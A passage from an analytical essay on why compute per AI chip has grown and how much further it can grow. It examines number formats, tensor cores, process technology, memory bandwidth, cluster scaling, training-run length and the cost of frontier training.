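| B200 | 2024 | 20,000 | 4-bit, with sparsity, two dies |

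At these peak speeds, multiplying the two tables in the example would take 35 milliseconds on the K20X and 7 microseconds on the B200. But the B200 would use far less precise numbers and need one table to have zeros in the right places.

Dally splits the gain into factors that multiply together. The shares are in logarithms, as in the earlier table for effective compute.

| Source of gain | Ten years | Share | Twelve years | Share |
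|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number formats | 16× | 40% | 32× | 41% |
| Complex instructions | 12.5× | 37% | 12.5× | 30% |
| Process technology | 2.5× | 13% | 3× | 13% |
| Sparsity | 2× | 10% | 2× | 8% |
| Larger die area | – | – | 2× | 8% |
| Product | 1,000× | 100% | 4,800× | 100% |

By this account, process technology made chips about 9.6 per cent faster each year in both periods. That alone would have doubled speed every 7.6 years, while all the improvements together doubled it about every year.

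The split depends on Dally's choice to judge process technology by performance per watt, which he explained in Singapore. He noted that the spacing of the wires on a chip had shrunk by slightly less than a factor of three. At a fixed voltage, energy per operation falls in proportion to size, so a threefold shrink gives about a threefold gain. Dennard scaling would have given a 27-fold gain because the voltage would also have fallen.

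The same shrink also lets designers fit up to nine times as many transistors on each square millimetre. The K20X had about 7 billion transistors and the H100 has 80 billion, on a die less than one and a half times as large. Tensor cores and other new circuits need those transistors, so NVIDIA could not have achieved the full gains that Dally credits to instructions and formats if chip makers had stopped shrinking transistors in 2012. The 13 per cent figure therefore understates how much the result depended on process technology.

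Dally may credit number formats with too much of the gain. He counts a fourfold gain for each halving from 32 to 16 to 8 bits, which reflects the energy saved in multiplication. On an actual chip, each halving usually only doubles speed. By that measure, formats would account for 4-fold of the 1,000-fold gain, or 20 per cent on a logarithmic scale, and better circuits and additional transistors would account for the rest.

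Some of the speedup also came from using more power. Dally's 2024 slides show a 1,250-fold gain in efficiency, a quarter of the gain in speed, so the newest chip in the comparison draws about four times as much power as the oldest.

The comparison also starts with the K20X, which NVIDIA designed for graphics and scientific computing. Those uses need longer numbers, so part of the 1,000-fold gain came from adapting a general chip to AI. The comparison uses peak inference speeds at the shortest available number format. Much of the arithmetic in training needs more precision, so 1,000-fold overstates how much faster training became on one chip.

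### The record of 102 datacentre chips

Del Sozzo and colleagues kept number formats apart as far as they could. They collected the specifications of 102 NVIDIA datacentre GPUs released from 2007 to 2025, and for each measure they fitted an exponential curve

Y = α × e^(βt)

where Y is the measure, such as 16-bit speed, t is the year, and α and β are constants chosen to fit the data. The yearly growth factor is e^β, and the doubling time follows from it as before. They did this for all the chips and again for the fastest chip of each year.

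| Measure | Doubling time, all chips | Doubling time, fastest chip each year |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed | 1.43 years | 1.32 years |
| 32-bit speed | 1.67 years | 1.52 years |
| Memory size | 3.29 years | 2.66 years |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.41 years | 2.68 years |
| Launch price | 5.03 years | 3.39 years |
| Power | 15 years | 8.45 years |

These speeds leave out sparsity; including it would shorten the 16-bit doubling time for all chips to 1.27 years. For the fastest chips, 16-bit speed grew by 68.7 per cent a year, only a little slower than Intel's desktop processors improved in the late 1990s, when Dennard scaling still worked. At least for 16-bit arithmetic, designers had found other ways to get almost all the gains that Dennard scaling once provided.

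Making chips faster with less help from transistor gains took more power and money. The fastest chip of 2007 used 171 watts, while the fastest of 2025 used 1,100 watts. Prices rose even faster than power, though speed per dollar still improved. The price trend is the least certain of these results, because large customers negotiate privately and Del Sozzo and colleagues had to leave out about a third of the chips, which had no published price.

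Memory bandwidth, the amount of data a chip can read or write each second, also fell behind computing speed. Over ten years at the rates for all chips, 16-bit speed grows about 127-fold, while memory bandwidth grows less than 8-fold. To stay busy, a chip must therefore do about 16 times as many operations on each number it reads. Large matrix multiplications allow this because they use each number in thousands of calculations, but work that uses each number only a few times speeds up much less than the peak speeds suggest.

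The speed of 64-bit arithmetic, which many scientific programs need, doubled every 2.05 to 3.79 years, depending on the type of chip, but has fallen since 2022 in NVIDIA's fastest GPUs. By 2025 AMD's best datacentre GPU was about 63 times as fast as NVIDIA's at 64-bit arithmetic. NVIDIA had given the chip space to the short number formats that AI uses, so part of the AI gain came from giving up speed that other users need.

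Del Sozzo and colleagues object to Huang's law because it mixes number formats. In NVIDIA's 2024 version, speed rises from 19 trillion 16-bit operations per second in 2016 to 20,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, with sparsity, in 2024. That is about 1,000-fold in eight years, or 138 per cent a year, roughly twice the growth rate they found for 16-bit arithmetic. If sparsity doubled the speed and the move from 16 to 4 bits quadrupled it, the remaining gain is about 130-fold. They add that number formats cannot keep shrinking, so forecasts that extend the mixed trend will be too high.

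Del Sozzo and colleagues' objection is sound, but it also partly applies to their own figures. NVIDIA's chips had no 16-bit circuits before 2016, so the 16-bit series uses 32-bit speeds for those years. They defend this by arguing that 16-bit numbers gave developers no extra speed at the time. From 2020, the 32-bit series uses tensor-core speeds for the TF32 format, which has only 19 bits.

The doubling time of 1.67 years depends heavily on the switch to tensor cores and a shorter format. Epoch AI's table of chip speeds lists NVIDIA's Blackwell Ultra at 80 trillion operations per second in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic and 1,200 trillion in TF32. From the K20X to Blackwell Ultra, ordinary 32-bit speed rose only about 20-fold in almost 13 years, doubling about every three years.

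### Why Epoch AI measures slower growth

Rahman's 2024 paper for Epoch AI, *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, found that 16-bit speed grew by 36 per cent a year, while Del Sozzo and colleagues found 62 per cent. Over five years, the slower rate multiplies speed by less than 5 and the faster one by about 11.

Tensor cores explain part of the gap. Epoch AI tracks ordinary and tensor-core speeds separately, while Del Sozzo and colleagues switch to tensor-core speeds as soon as a chip has them. The V100 could do 31 trillion 16-bit operations per second on its ordinary cores and about 125 trillion on its tensor cores. A trend based on ordinary speeds leaves out this fourfold jump. Rahman describes the gains from tensor cores and new number formats as coming on top of the 36 per cent.

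According to Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023), 16-bit tensor cores were on average about 8 times as fast as ordinary 32-bit arithmetic on the same chip, and 8-bit tensor cores were about 13 times as fast. On the H100, they were 15 and 30 times as fast. At the ordinary rate of one doubling every 2.3 years, an 8-fold gain would take about seven years.

Estimates of progress also depend on which chips are included. Rahman used data on more than 170 AI chips from many companies, including consumer graphics cards and Google's own processors. Del Sozzo and colleagues argue that this gives too much weight to chips that few AI developers use. They included only NVIDIA's datacentre GPUs, which dominate the market, so their estimate is closer to the progress that most developers experienced.

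For looking back, I-beam-like precision in one number is less useful than knowing what it includes.

Del Sozzo and colleagues' rate includes the gain from the arrival of tensor cores, so extending it assumes that designers will find another improvement as good. Epoch AI's rate excludes that gain, which makes it safer for forecasting a period without such an improvement.

Comparing two NVIDIA chips gives a similar result. The V100 of 2017, which already had tensor cores, could do 125 trillion 16-bit operations per second without sparsity. The B300 of 2025 can do 2,500 trillion, a 20-fold gain, or a doubling about every 1.9 years. But the B300 has two dies. Each die is 10 times as fast as the V100, a doubling about every two and a half years, and draws nearly twice as much power.

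Epoch AI's rate is close to the 1.4-fold yearly growth in the illustrative table for effective compute. Del Sozzo and colleagues' rate is higher, so algorithms would have to improve faster to make up for a stall in compute per chip, by about 4.9-fold a year instead of 4.2-fold.

### Gains that designers can make only once

When smaller transistors no longer made chips faster automatically, designers made up most of the lost growth in speed by using parallel cores, tensor cores and numbers with fewer bits. This supports the idea that engineers can work around a stalled input. It even supports the strong conclusion for a time, since 16-bit speed kept growing at nearly the rate of the late 1990s.

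Much of this growth came from removing waste, however, and designers can remove only so much. They have already halved the number of bits three times, from 32 to 4, and two more halvings would leave a single bit. Tensor cores have cut instruction overhead so far that eliminating the remaining 11 per cent would save little. NVIDIA can remove its 64-bit circuits only once, and the present form of sparsity can at most double speed.

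In Dally's 12-year account, number formats, complex instructions and sparsity make up 79 per cent of the growth, measured in logarithms. Process technology and the second die account for the rest, a 6-fold gain, or a doubling every 4.6 years. This probably underestimates the underlying rate, because Dally's figure for process technology leaves out much of the benefit of having more transistors. The comparison of the V100 with one die of the B300 suggests a doubling time nearer two and a half years.

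Designers can keep adding dies to a chip, but each additional die requires more silicon and power. A GPU with four dies would count as one chip in the statistics, even though it would be much like four smaller chips wired closely together. Part of the recent growth in compute per chip therefore comes from putting more hardware in each chip.

Chips are still getting faster. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis expected Rubin, NVIDIA's successor to Blackwell, to do 50,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second without sparsity. That is more than three times the speed of the B300, which also has two large compute dies, in the same number format. According to Merritt, Dally expects Huang's law to continue. Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that even their slower trends will last, because shorter numbers and extra dies are short-term solutions that may soon bring diminishing returns.

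## How much improvement is left in a single chip

A chip's speed depends on how many bits each operation uses, how much energy each operation takes, and how much silicon and power the chip has. Its memory determines how much of that speed a program can use. Shorter numbers and specialised circuits can bring little further improvement. The energy used per operation can fall much further before it reaches physical limits, but process technology is now reducing it only slowly.

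### Fewer bits per number

Precision can be halved only twice more, from 4 bits to 1, which would make chips at most four times as fast. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that 16-bit speed doubled every 1.43 years. At that rate, a fourfold gain would keep the trend going for less than three years.

Training has slightly more room for improvement than inference because it still uses numbers with more bits. According to NVIDIA's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), many developers now train in 8 bits, and 4-bit arithmetic is two or three times as fast, depending on the chip.

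A 4-bit floating-point number can take only 15 values: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 6 and their negatives. In NVIDIA's NVFP4 format, each block of 16 numbers therefore shares a scale factor. If the largest number in a block is 0.3, the chip can use a scale factor of 0.05 and store that number as 6. Dividing 0.12 by the same factor gives 2.4, which the chip rounds to 2 and later reads back as 0.10. A value of 0.01 rounds to zero. The scale factor takes 8 bits, or half a bit per number. With 1-bit numbers in blocks of the same size, scale factors would make up a third of the data.

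Errors of this size can ruin a training run, so NVIDIA's engineers limit them in several ways:

- They keep about 15 per cent of the network's layers, mostly the last ones, in 16 bits.
- They mix neighbouring numbers together before rounding in one step of the calculation, so that a single large number does not push the others to zero.
- They use the same rounded parameters to make predictions and to work out corrections.
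- They round the corrections at random. A value of 2.4 becomes 2 with a probability of 60 per cent and 3 with a probability of 40 per cent, so the average stays right.

NVIDIA trained a 4-bit model with 12 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Its loss, a measure of prediction error, stayed within 1 per cent of an 8-bit version's for most of the run and ended slightly more than 1.5 per cent higher. The two models scored almost the same on a broad knowledge test, but the 4-bit model scored about three points lower on coding.

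The company has since trained a much larger model, *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), which has 550 billion parameters, on 20 trillion tokens. To estimate how much 4-bit training had worsened the model, engineers copied it at three points in the run and continued training each copy in 16 bits. The difference in loss between the 4-bit run and the 16-bit copies averaged less than 0.4 per cent. The test is indirect because every copy had already been trained in 4 bits on trillions of tokens.

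Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, compared 4-bit with 16-bit training. After a trillion tokens, their best 4-bit method left a gap of just under 1.2 per cent for a model with 8 billion parameters and 0.81 per cent for one with 30 billion. When they used 4 bits for every layer of the smaller model, training broke down after about 300 billion tokens. Weaker methods often looked better at first, and the ranking settled only well after 150 billion tokens, so short experiments are a poor guide to which method will work in a full run.

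A small gap in loss can offset a noticeable part of the gain in speed. Suppose that doubling training compute lowers loss by 3.4 per cent. Closing a gap of 1.5 per cent would then require 1.35 times as much compute, so doubling the speed would produce an effective speedup of only about 1.5 times. Closing a gap of 0.4 per cent would require about 8 per cent more compute.

The layers that stay in 16 bits also limit the gain. Amdahl's law gives the overall speedup when only part of a job becomes faster:

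speedup = 1 / (1 − p + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original running time that is sped up, and s is how many times as fast that share runs. If 85 per cent of the work moves from 16 bits to 4 and runs four times as fast, training runs 2.8 times as fast, or 1/(0.15 + 0.85/4). One-bit arithmetic would run that part 16 times as fast as 16-bit arithmetic, but the whole job only 4.9 times as fast. Moving from 4 bits to 1 would therefore make training only 1.8 times as fast, even though the part that moved would run four times as fast.

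Shorter numbers also leave the model with less capacity. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, trained 465 language models at different precisions and fitted a scaling law in which fewer bits act like fewer parameters:

effective parameters = N × (1 − e^(−P/γ))³

Kumar and colleagues assume that the cost of training on a given amount of data is proportional to N × P, where N is the number of parameters and P is the number of bits. For a fixed budget, the number of effective parameters is then proportional to (1 − e^(−P/γ))³/P, where γ measures how sensitive the model is to rounding. The table uses γ = 4, an illustrative value that puts the best precision between 7 and 8 bits, as they found.

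| Bits | Effective share of parameters | Effective parameters per unit of cost (16-bit = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 95% | 1 |
| 8 | 65% | 1.37 |
| 4 | 25% | 1.07 |
| 2 | 6% | 0.52 |
| 1 | 1% | 0.18 |

By this law, 4-bit training is hardly better than 16-bit training, and training with fewer than 4 bits is worse. The law is probably too pessimistic about 4 bits, because Kumar and colleagues fitted it to whole-number formats without NVIDIA's later methods and tested it only on models of up to 1.7 billion parameters. But nobody has shown similar success with 1-bit or 2-bit training at scale.

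*1-Bit Wonder* (2026) describes a model with 31 billion 1-bit parameters. It reduces the precision of only the parameters, which saves memory but leaves the multiplications in training at higher precision. *ParetoQ*, as summarised in *Baseline Shape Decides the Verdict* (2026), found that models with 2 bits or fewer per parameter need more training data, and that developers get better results by spending about the first 90 per cent of the training budget at full precision.

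Larger training runs may also need more bits per number. Under Kumar and colleagues' law, the best precision is the same for every compute budget, as long as developers can choose the model's size freely. But *Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining* (2026) predicts that the best precision rises with the budget. *Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) finds that beyond some point more data makes a low-precision model worse, which also suggests that larger runs need higher precision. If these results hold for frontier models, shorter numbers will help the largest runs least.

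### What specialised circuits can still add

Tensor cores have already removed most of the instruction overhead in GPUs. Dally says 11 per cent is left, and removing it would allow only 1.12 times as many operations for the same energy.

Fuchs and Wentzlaff (2019), in *The accelerator wall*, measured how quickly such gains run out. They divided each chip's total improvement by the improvement they expected from its transistors alone, and called the result the chip specialisation return. Bitcoin mining was their clearest example, because mining chips repeat one fixed calculation. In about four years, the speed of these chips per square millimetre rose 510-fold. Better transistors account for a 307-fold gain, which leaves 1.7-fold for better design, and the design gain stopped growing in the last two years of that period. The speed of video decoding chips rose up to 64-fold, but the best chips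 made slightly worse use of their transistors than the first chip in the series, from 2006.

According to an article for SIGARCH, an association of computer designers, a fixed, simple calculation leaves little to improve after the first good design, and work that can be split among many cores speeds up mostly because extra transistors make room for more cores.

Fuchs and Wentzlaff expected 5-nanometre chips to be the last generation. They projected that GPUs would then draw graphics at most 1.4 to 2.5 times as fast as the best chips they had studied, while reprogrammable chips running image recognition networks would improve by a factor of 2.1 to 3.4. Manufacturers have since moved on to 3 nanometres, so they set the end point too early. The graphics projection is also of little use for predicting gains in AI, where tensor cores and numbers with fewer bits brought much larger improvements.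 But matrix multiplication is almost as fixed a calculation as Bitcoin mining, and designers have now made the obvious improvements to chips for it too.

Designers could still add circuits for other parts of a neural network. If one part takes 20 per cent of the running time and a new circuit makes it ten times as fast, the whole network runs 1.22 times as fast, by Amdahl's law. A new model architecture could create more such opportunities, though each would also be a one-time gain.

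### Smaller transistors and less energy

Process technology still improves, but unevenly. The following estimates come from *Defying Moore*, an article on the economics of chip making, with 12-nanometre technology as the baseline. (These names are labels. On a 3-nanometre process, neighbouring transistor gates are about 48 nanometres apart.)

| Process technology | Area | Power | Cost per transistor |
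|---|---|---|---|
| 12 nm | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 nm | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| 5 nm | 0.22 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| 3 nm | 0.14 | 0.43 | 0.50 |

The last step shrinks the circuit by more than a third but saves no power and makes each transistor only 4 per cent cheaper. A designer can therefore fit more transistors on the chip but may not have the power to run them all.

The chip industry publishes its expectations in the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, cite its 2022 edition, which expects the spacing between gates to fall from 48 to only 38 nanometres by 2037. They take 0.6 volts from the same roadmap, against about 0.7 at the time. They calculate the energy that a chip uses to charge its wires during one operation as

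energy = capacitance per metre × length of each wire × number of wires × voltage²

The roadmap projects no change in capacitance per metre. If wires shorten in proportion to the gates and the number of wires stays the same, energy falls by a factor of only 48/38 × (0.7/0.6)², or about 1.7, over fifteen years.

Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu then asked how energy-efficient present chip technology could become in principle. They added the energy for switching transistors to the energy for charging wires, gave each quantity a range, and drew values at random from the ranges. Their central estimate of the limit is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per joule. They assume that a 16-bit operation takes 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one, which makes the limit about 207 times the efficiency of NVIDIA's H100.

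At the past rate for GPUs, one doubling every 2.7 years, a 207-fold gain would take about 21 years from the H100's release in 2022. But the estimate is very uncertain, with a one-standard-deviation range of about 40-fold to 1,000-fold. Much of the uncertainty comes from the voltage, which is assumed to lie between 0.1 and 0.6 volts. The energy used by wires scales with the square of the voltage, so this range alone changes it 36-fold. The central estimate needs voltages well below the roadmap's, so it shows what physics may allow but is a poor guide to what manufacturers will achieve by 2037.

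In Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* (2022), Hobbhahn and Besiroglu made an earlier forecast using data on 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. Their model predicted a GPU's speed from the size of its transistors and its number of cores. They assumed that transistors could not shrink below about 0.7 nanometres and that each core needs a minimum number of transistors. Their median dates for reaching these two limits were 2030 and 2033. They expected GPU speed to level off between 2027 and 2035, at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ ordinary 32-bit operations per second.

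NVIDIA's datacentre chips seem to have levelled off early in ordinary 32-bit speed. The H100 reached 67 trillion operations per second in 2022, and Blackwell Ultra reached 80 trillion three years later, just below the forecast range. That is growth of about 6 per cent a year. But AMD's MI300X reached 163 trillion in 2023, so physical limits don't explain NVIDIA's slowdown. NVIDIA chose to use its transistors for tensor cores, which the forecast leaves out, and 16-bit tensor speed rose 2.5-fold over the same three years. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu may still prove right about ordinary 32-bit speed, but AI developers no longer depend on it. Their model also leaves out stacked chips and treats process names as sizes, which they defend by showing that the names had closely followed the smallest dimension of a transistor.

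### When data arrive too slowly

A chip with fast arithmetic can still run slowly if its memory cannot supply the numbers in time. The roofline model calculates the highest speed a program can reach:

attainable speed = the smaller of (peak speed) and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte)

The last term is the number of operations the chip does for each byte it moves to or from memory. The H100 can do 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second and move 3.35 trillion bytes per second. It therefore has to do about 295 operations per byte (989/3.35) to reach its peak.

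Multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about 2n³ operations. At two bytes per number, reading both matrices and writing the result moves 6n² bytes, if the chip reads each number only once. That gives n/3 operations per byte. Multiplying a matrix by a vector gives only about one operation per byte, because the chip uses each number in the matrix once. Speeds in the table are in trillions of operations per second.

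| Calculation | Operations per byte | Speed on the H100 | Speed if arithmetic were twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two 4,096 × 4,096 tables | 1,365 | 989 | 1,978 |
| Two 300 × 300 tables | 100 | 335 | 335 |
| One 4,096 × 4,096 table and a list | 1 | 3.35 | 3.35 |

Only the largest calculation gains from faster arithmetic. If arithmetic became more than about 4.6 times as fast and memory did not improve, even that calculation would wait for data. Developers can use larger tables only if the model and the training method allow it.

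Real training mixes calculations of all these kinds. *Defying Moore* estimates what a move from 12-nanometre to 3-nanometre technology would bring for such a mix. The smaller transistors would make arithmetic 14.5 times as fast on a chip of the same size. For a language model, the article assumes that 64 per cent of the running time depends on arithmetic, 26 per cent on memory bandwidth and 10 per cent on short delays. If bandwidth stays the same and the delays shrink 2.6-fold, the speedup is

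1 / (0.64/14.5 + 0.26/1 + 0.10/2.6) = 2.9

In this example, even infinitely fast arithmetic would raise the gain to only 3.3-fold, while doubling the bandwidth would raise it to 4.7-fold. A test on two NVIDIA chips gave some support to the model, which predicted that the A100 would train the language model BERT 2.3 times as fast as the V100. The measured gain was 2.1-fold. However, assuming fixed bandwidth is too strict for a long forecast, because memory also improves, though much more slowly than arithmetic.

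Accessing memory also uses far more energy than arithmetic. Fetching a 16-bit number from memory takes about 80 picojoules, over 500 times as much as one 16-bit operation, according to Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu. Faster memory therefore has to use less energy to move each number, or moving data will use up the chip's power.

### Ways to get past these limits

Chip makers already shorten the distance data travels by stacking memory dies and placing them next to the processor. Better stacks will probably increase bandwidth, provided manufacturers can make enough of them. Stacking compute dies on each other is harder because twice the heat must escape through the same surface. AMD's MI300X instead stacks its compute dies on dies that mostly hold fast memory and connections.

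Chips can also get much larger. Cerebras, an American chip company, sells a processor that covers most of a silicon wafer and has about 57 times the area of an H100. In 2025, NVIDIA announced plans to release a GPU with four large dies in 2027. Much of the gain from these larger designs comes from the extra silicon, as it did with Blackwell's second die.

Optical links use light to carry data between chips. They already connect machines in datacentres, and companies are now moving them closer to the processors. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu put the energy needed to send a bit off a chip at 1 to 10 picojoules, compared with 0.6 to send it across the chip, so more efficient links could save a lot of energy. Optical links would help many chips work as one, but would not speed up the arithmetic on any single chip.

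Processing in memory puts simple arithmetic circuits inside memory chips. Samsung announced such a chip in 2021 and claimed it more than doubled the performance of an AI system. The approach suits calculations that use each number only once, such as the one in the last row of the roofline table. It helps much less with the large matrix multiplications in training, which reuse each number many times.

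Better designs might even make old process technology competitive. *Defying Moore* presents Galileo, a specialised design for 12-nanometre chips, and reports that it could outperform NVIDIA's 7-nanometre A100 and 5-nanometre H100. This result comes from modelling and simulation, so a working chip might do worse. If the result is right, current GPUs still waste more than Dally's 11 per cent, which covers only instruction overhead.

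To keep growing 1.4-fold a year from 2026 to 2037, compute per chip would have to rise about 40-fold. One-bit arithmetic, removing all instruction overhead and the roadmap's energy savings would together increase it by roughly 3.4-fold (1.8 × 1.12 × 1.7) at constant power. The remaining factor of about 12 would have to come from more silicon and power, or from savings that the roadmap does not include.

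Such savings exist. The B300 does about 1.6 times as many 16-bit operations per joule as the H100, which came out three years earlier and is made with nearly the same process technology. The gain therefore didn't depend on shorter numbers or much smaller transistors. If designers could repeat it every three years until 2037, efficiency would rise another 5.6-fold, only about half of what is missing.

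## Using more chips for longer

Developers can train larger models without faster chips by connecting more chips and running them for longer. According to Epoch AI's figures for November 2026, the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, while training costs have grown 3.5-fold. A dollar has therefore bought about 1.43 times as much compute each year as the year before. On a logarithmic scale, higher spending accounts for 78 per cent of the growth in compute and cheaper computation for 22 per cent.

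Epoch AI also measured price-performance directly and found that it has risen by a factor of 1.49 a year since 2023. That is close to 1.43, but the two rates cover different periods. The recent growth was also uneven, with price-performance rising only 6 per cent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubling each year as buyers switched to NVIDIA's Blackwell chips.

### Where the growth came from

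Epoch AI estimated how fast each factor has grown since 2018. The shares use logarithms, as before.

| Factor | Growth per year | Share of growth (rounded) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69× | 41% |
| Running time | 1.53× | 33% |
| Compute per chip | 1.41× | 27% |

The three factors multiply to 3.6-fold growth a year. This is somewhat less than the 4.2-fold growth Epoch AI measured directly, because some models lack data on one or more factors. The share of the chips' peak speed used in training also rose about 1.1-fold a year, but only 22 models had usable figures.

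*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) attributes more of the growth to faster chips. It found that the speed of the leading machines used by developers for training grew 2.5-fold a year from 2019 to 2025, with the number of chips and the speed of each chip both growing about 1.6-fold a year. Chip speed rose faster than in Epoch AI's estimate, probably because the largest machines use the newest chips. If running time also grew 1.4-fold a year, faster chips contributed about 37 per cent of the growth in training compute.

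### How developers divide the work

Training proceeds in steps, and in each step the chips use a batch of text to correct the parameters. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, describe four main ways to divide this work:

- **Data parallelism:** groups of chips hold copies of the model and process different parts of the batch. They have to combine their corrections after every step.
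- **Tensor parallelism:** several chips share each matrix multiplication and exchange results within every layer.
- **Pipeline parallelism:** each group of chips holds a few layers and passes its results to the next group.
- **Expert parallelism:** some models contain many smaller networks, called experts, and use only a few for each token. Different chips hold different experts.

Developers combine these methods. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on 16,384 H100s. *RAPID-LLM* (2025) reports that in the last stage of training, Meta split each matrix 8 ways, each long text 16 ways and the layers into 16 groups, and ran 8 copies of this arrangement (8 × 16 × 16 × 8 = 16,384). The chips reached about 38 per cent of their peak speed.

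Dividing work among more chips makes each chip move more data per operation. Suppose eight chips share the multiplication of two 4,096 × 4,096 tables, and each multiplies two blocks of 2,048 × 2,048. Each chip does an eighth of the arithmetic but moves a quarter as much data as one chip would for the whole job, so it does half as many operations for each number it moves. With enough chips, moving data takes longer than the arithmetic.

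Pipelines also leave chips idle, because the last group has nothing to do until the first results reach it. In a simple pipeline, the idle share of time is

idle share = (s − 1) / (s − 1 + m)

where s is the number of groups and m is the number of pieces the batch is cut into. With 16 groups and 16 pieces, chips are idle 48 per cent of the time. With 128 pieces, this falls to 10 per cent, but the pieces are smaller, so each chip does less arithmetic for the data it loads. Newer schedules can remove nearly all the idle time at the cost of more memory.

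Larger batches would give every chip more to do, but they help less and less. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph approximate the progress from one step as proportional to 1/(1 + n/b), where b is the batch size and n measures how much the corrections vary from one example to another. Doubling the batch doubles the arithmetic in each step, but makes the step only 1.83 times as useful when b is a tenth of n, and 1.33 times as useful when b equals n.

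### How much speed large clusters lose

In recent tests, adding chips has only modestly reduced the speed of each one. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) reports that 16 times as many GPUs trained a model 14 times as fast, with each GPU's share of its peak speed falling from 53 to 46 per cent. Fan, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Tensor Parallelism*, tested a model with 2 trillion parameters on up to 12,288 of NVIDIA's newer GB300 chips. Each chip kept 98 per cent of its speed when they tripled both the number of chips and the batch size. Doubling the number of chips with the same batch size raised total speed only 1.84-fold. At that rate, a developer needs about 2.2 times as many chips to match the effect of chips that are twice as fast.

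Much larger clusters are harder to run efficiently. Si, Balaji and colleagues at Meta found that the usual communication methods were too slow for clusters of more than 100,000 GPUs, so they wrote new software (*Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs*, 2025). Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate that a three-month training run on H100s would start to lose much of its efficiency above about 10²⁸ FLOP. Faster links between machines could raise this limit to about 10³⁰ FLOP. Near 10³¹ FLOP, the run would become impossible because layers and training steps must run in sequence and every message takes some minimum time.

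These limits come from a simplified model of training, and hardware has already improved. The chips that trained GPT-4 had very fast links only within groups of eight, while Fan and colleagues used groups of 72.

### What longer runs and fuller use can still add

A developer who starts a long run early commits to the methods and hardware available at the start. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, argued that runs of more than 14 or 15 months would lose to shorter ones that started later with better methods and hardware. If methods and price-performance together improve at a continuous rate g, a run of length T that ends on a fixed date produces

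effective compute ∝ T × e^(−gT)

This is largest when T = 1/g. Epoch AI later used yearly growth of threefold for algorithms and 1.35-fold for price-performance, which gives g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 = 1.40 and a best length of 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. The uncertainty interval is 6.1 to 14.2 months.

Frontier training runs have become 1.4 times longer each year. On that trend, they would reach the best length, 8.6 months, around May 2027. They would last just over seven months in November 2026, so longer runs could then increase training compute only about another 1.2-fold. If price-performance stopped improving, developers would lose less by starting early, so the best length would rise to 10.9 months (1/ln 3 years) and the remaining gain to 1.5-fold. At the top of Epoch AI's interval, the remaining gain would be about twofold.

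The share of peak speed that chips reach can also rise only so far. *MLSYSIM* (2026) cites reported shares of 38 to 43 per cent for large runs on H100s and 46 per cent on Google's TPU chips. Raising the share from 40 per cent to 75, the top of the range that Asterisk gives, would increase the computing done by each chip 1.9-fold. However, faster arithmetic can lower the share, because data do not arrive any sooner. Fan and colleagues achieved 1,060 trillion operations per second on each chip, or 42 per cent of the 16-bit peak. But their tests used 8-bit arithmetic by default, which has a peak about twice as high, so the true share was probably nearer 21 per cent.

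Together, the 1.5-fold and 1.9-fold gains would equal about three years of growth in compute per chip. But the past trend already includes growth in running time, so once running time reaches its limit, developers have to replace that growth too. Based on Epoch AI's figures since 2018, if compute per chip and running time both stopped growing, the number of chips would have to rise 3.6-fold a year instead of 1.7-fold to keep total compute on trend.

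### Why a stall makes extra compute more expensive

At the recent rate of improvement in price-performance, a fixed budget buys twice as much compute after 1.7 years. If price-performance stopped improving, doubling compute would require doubling spending. The table shows what it would take to keep training compute growing fivefold a year, starting from an illustrative $1 billion run.

| Yearly growth in price-performance | Yearly growth in spending | Cost of a run after three years |
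|---|---|---|
| 1.49× | 3.4× | $38 billion |
| 1.2× | 4.2× | $72 billion |
| None | 5× | $125 billion |

Chips could still get cheaper without getting faster, because NVIDIA's prices include a large profit margin. In Epoch AI's data for late 2025, one of Google's TPU chips delivered 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as NVIDIA's GB300. The comparison favors Google because it counts what Google pays its manufacturing partners and doesn't add a profit margin for Google. Competition could pass part of this saving on to other buyers, but that would be a one-time price reduction.

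OpenAI has raised its spending on compute quickly, though not fivefold a year. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* puts that spending at around $6 billion in mid-2024 and roughly $13 billion in mid-2025, a rise of about 2.2-fold. If price-performance stalled and investors kept funding growth at that rate, OpenAI could buy only about 2.2 times as much compute each year as the year before.

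### Memory, electricity and construction

Each AI chip needs stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which come mostly from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* calls this memory perhaps the tightest limit on chip production in late 2025. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC joins the memory to the processor in a step called advanced packaging, another possible bottleneck. If chips stopped getting faster, the shortage would get worse, because all additional compute would require more memory and packaging.

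The supply of chips can still rise quickly. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, roughly 65 per cent more than in the previous quarter. Across the industry, the total computing power of new chips has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, but part of that growth comes from faster chips. Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of chips produced could grow 1.3-fold to twofold a year until 2030, far short of 3.6-fold.

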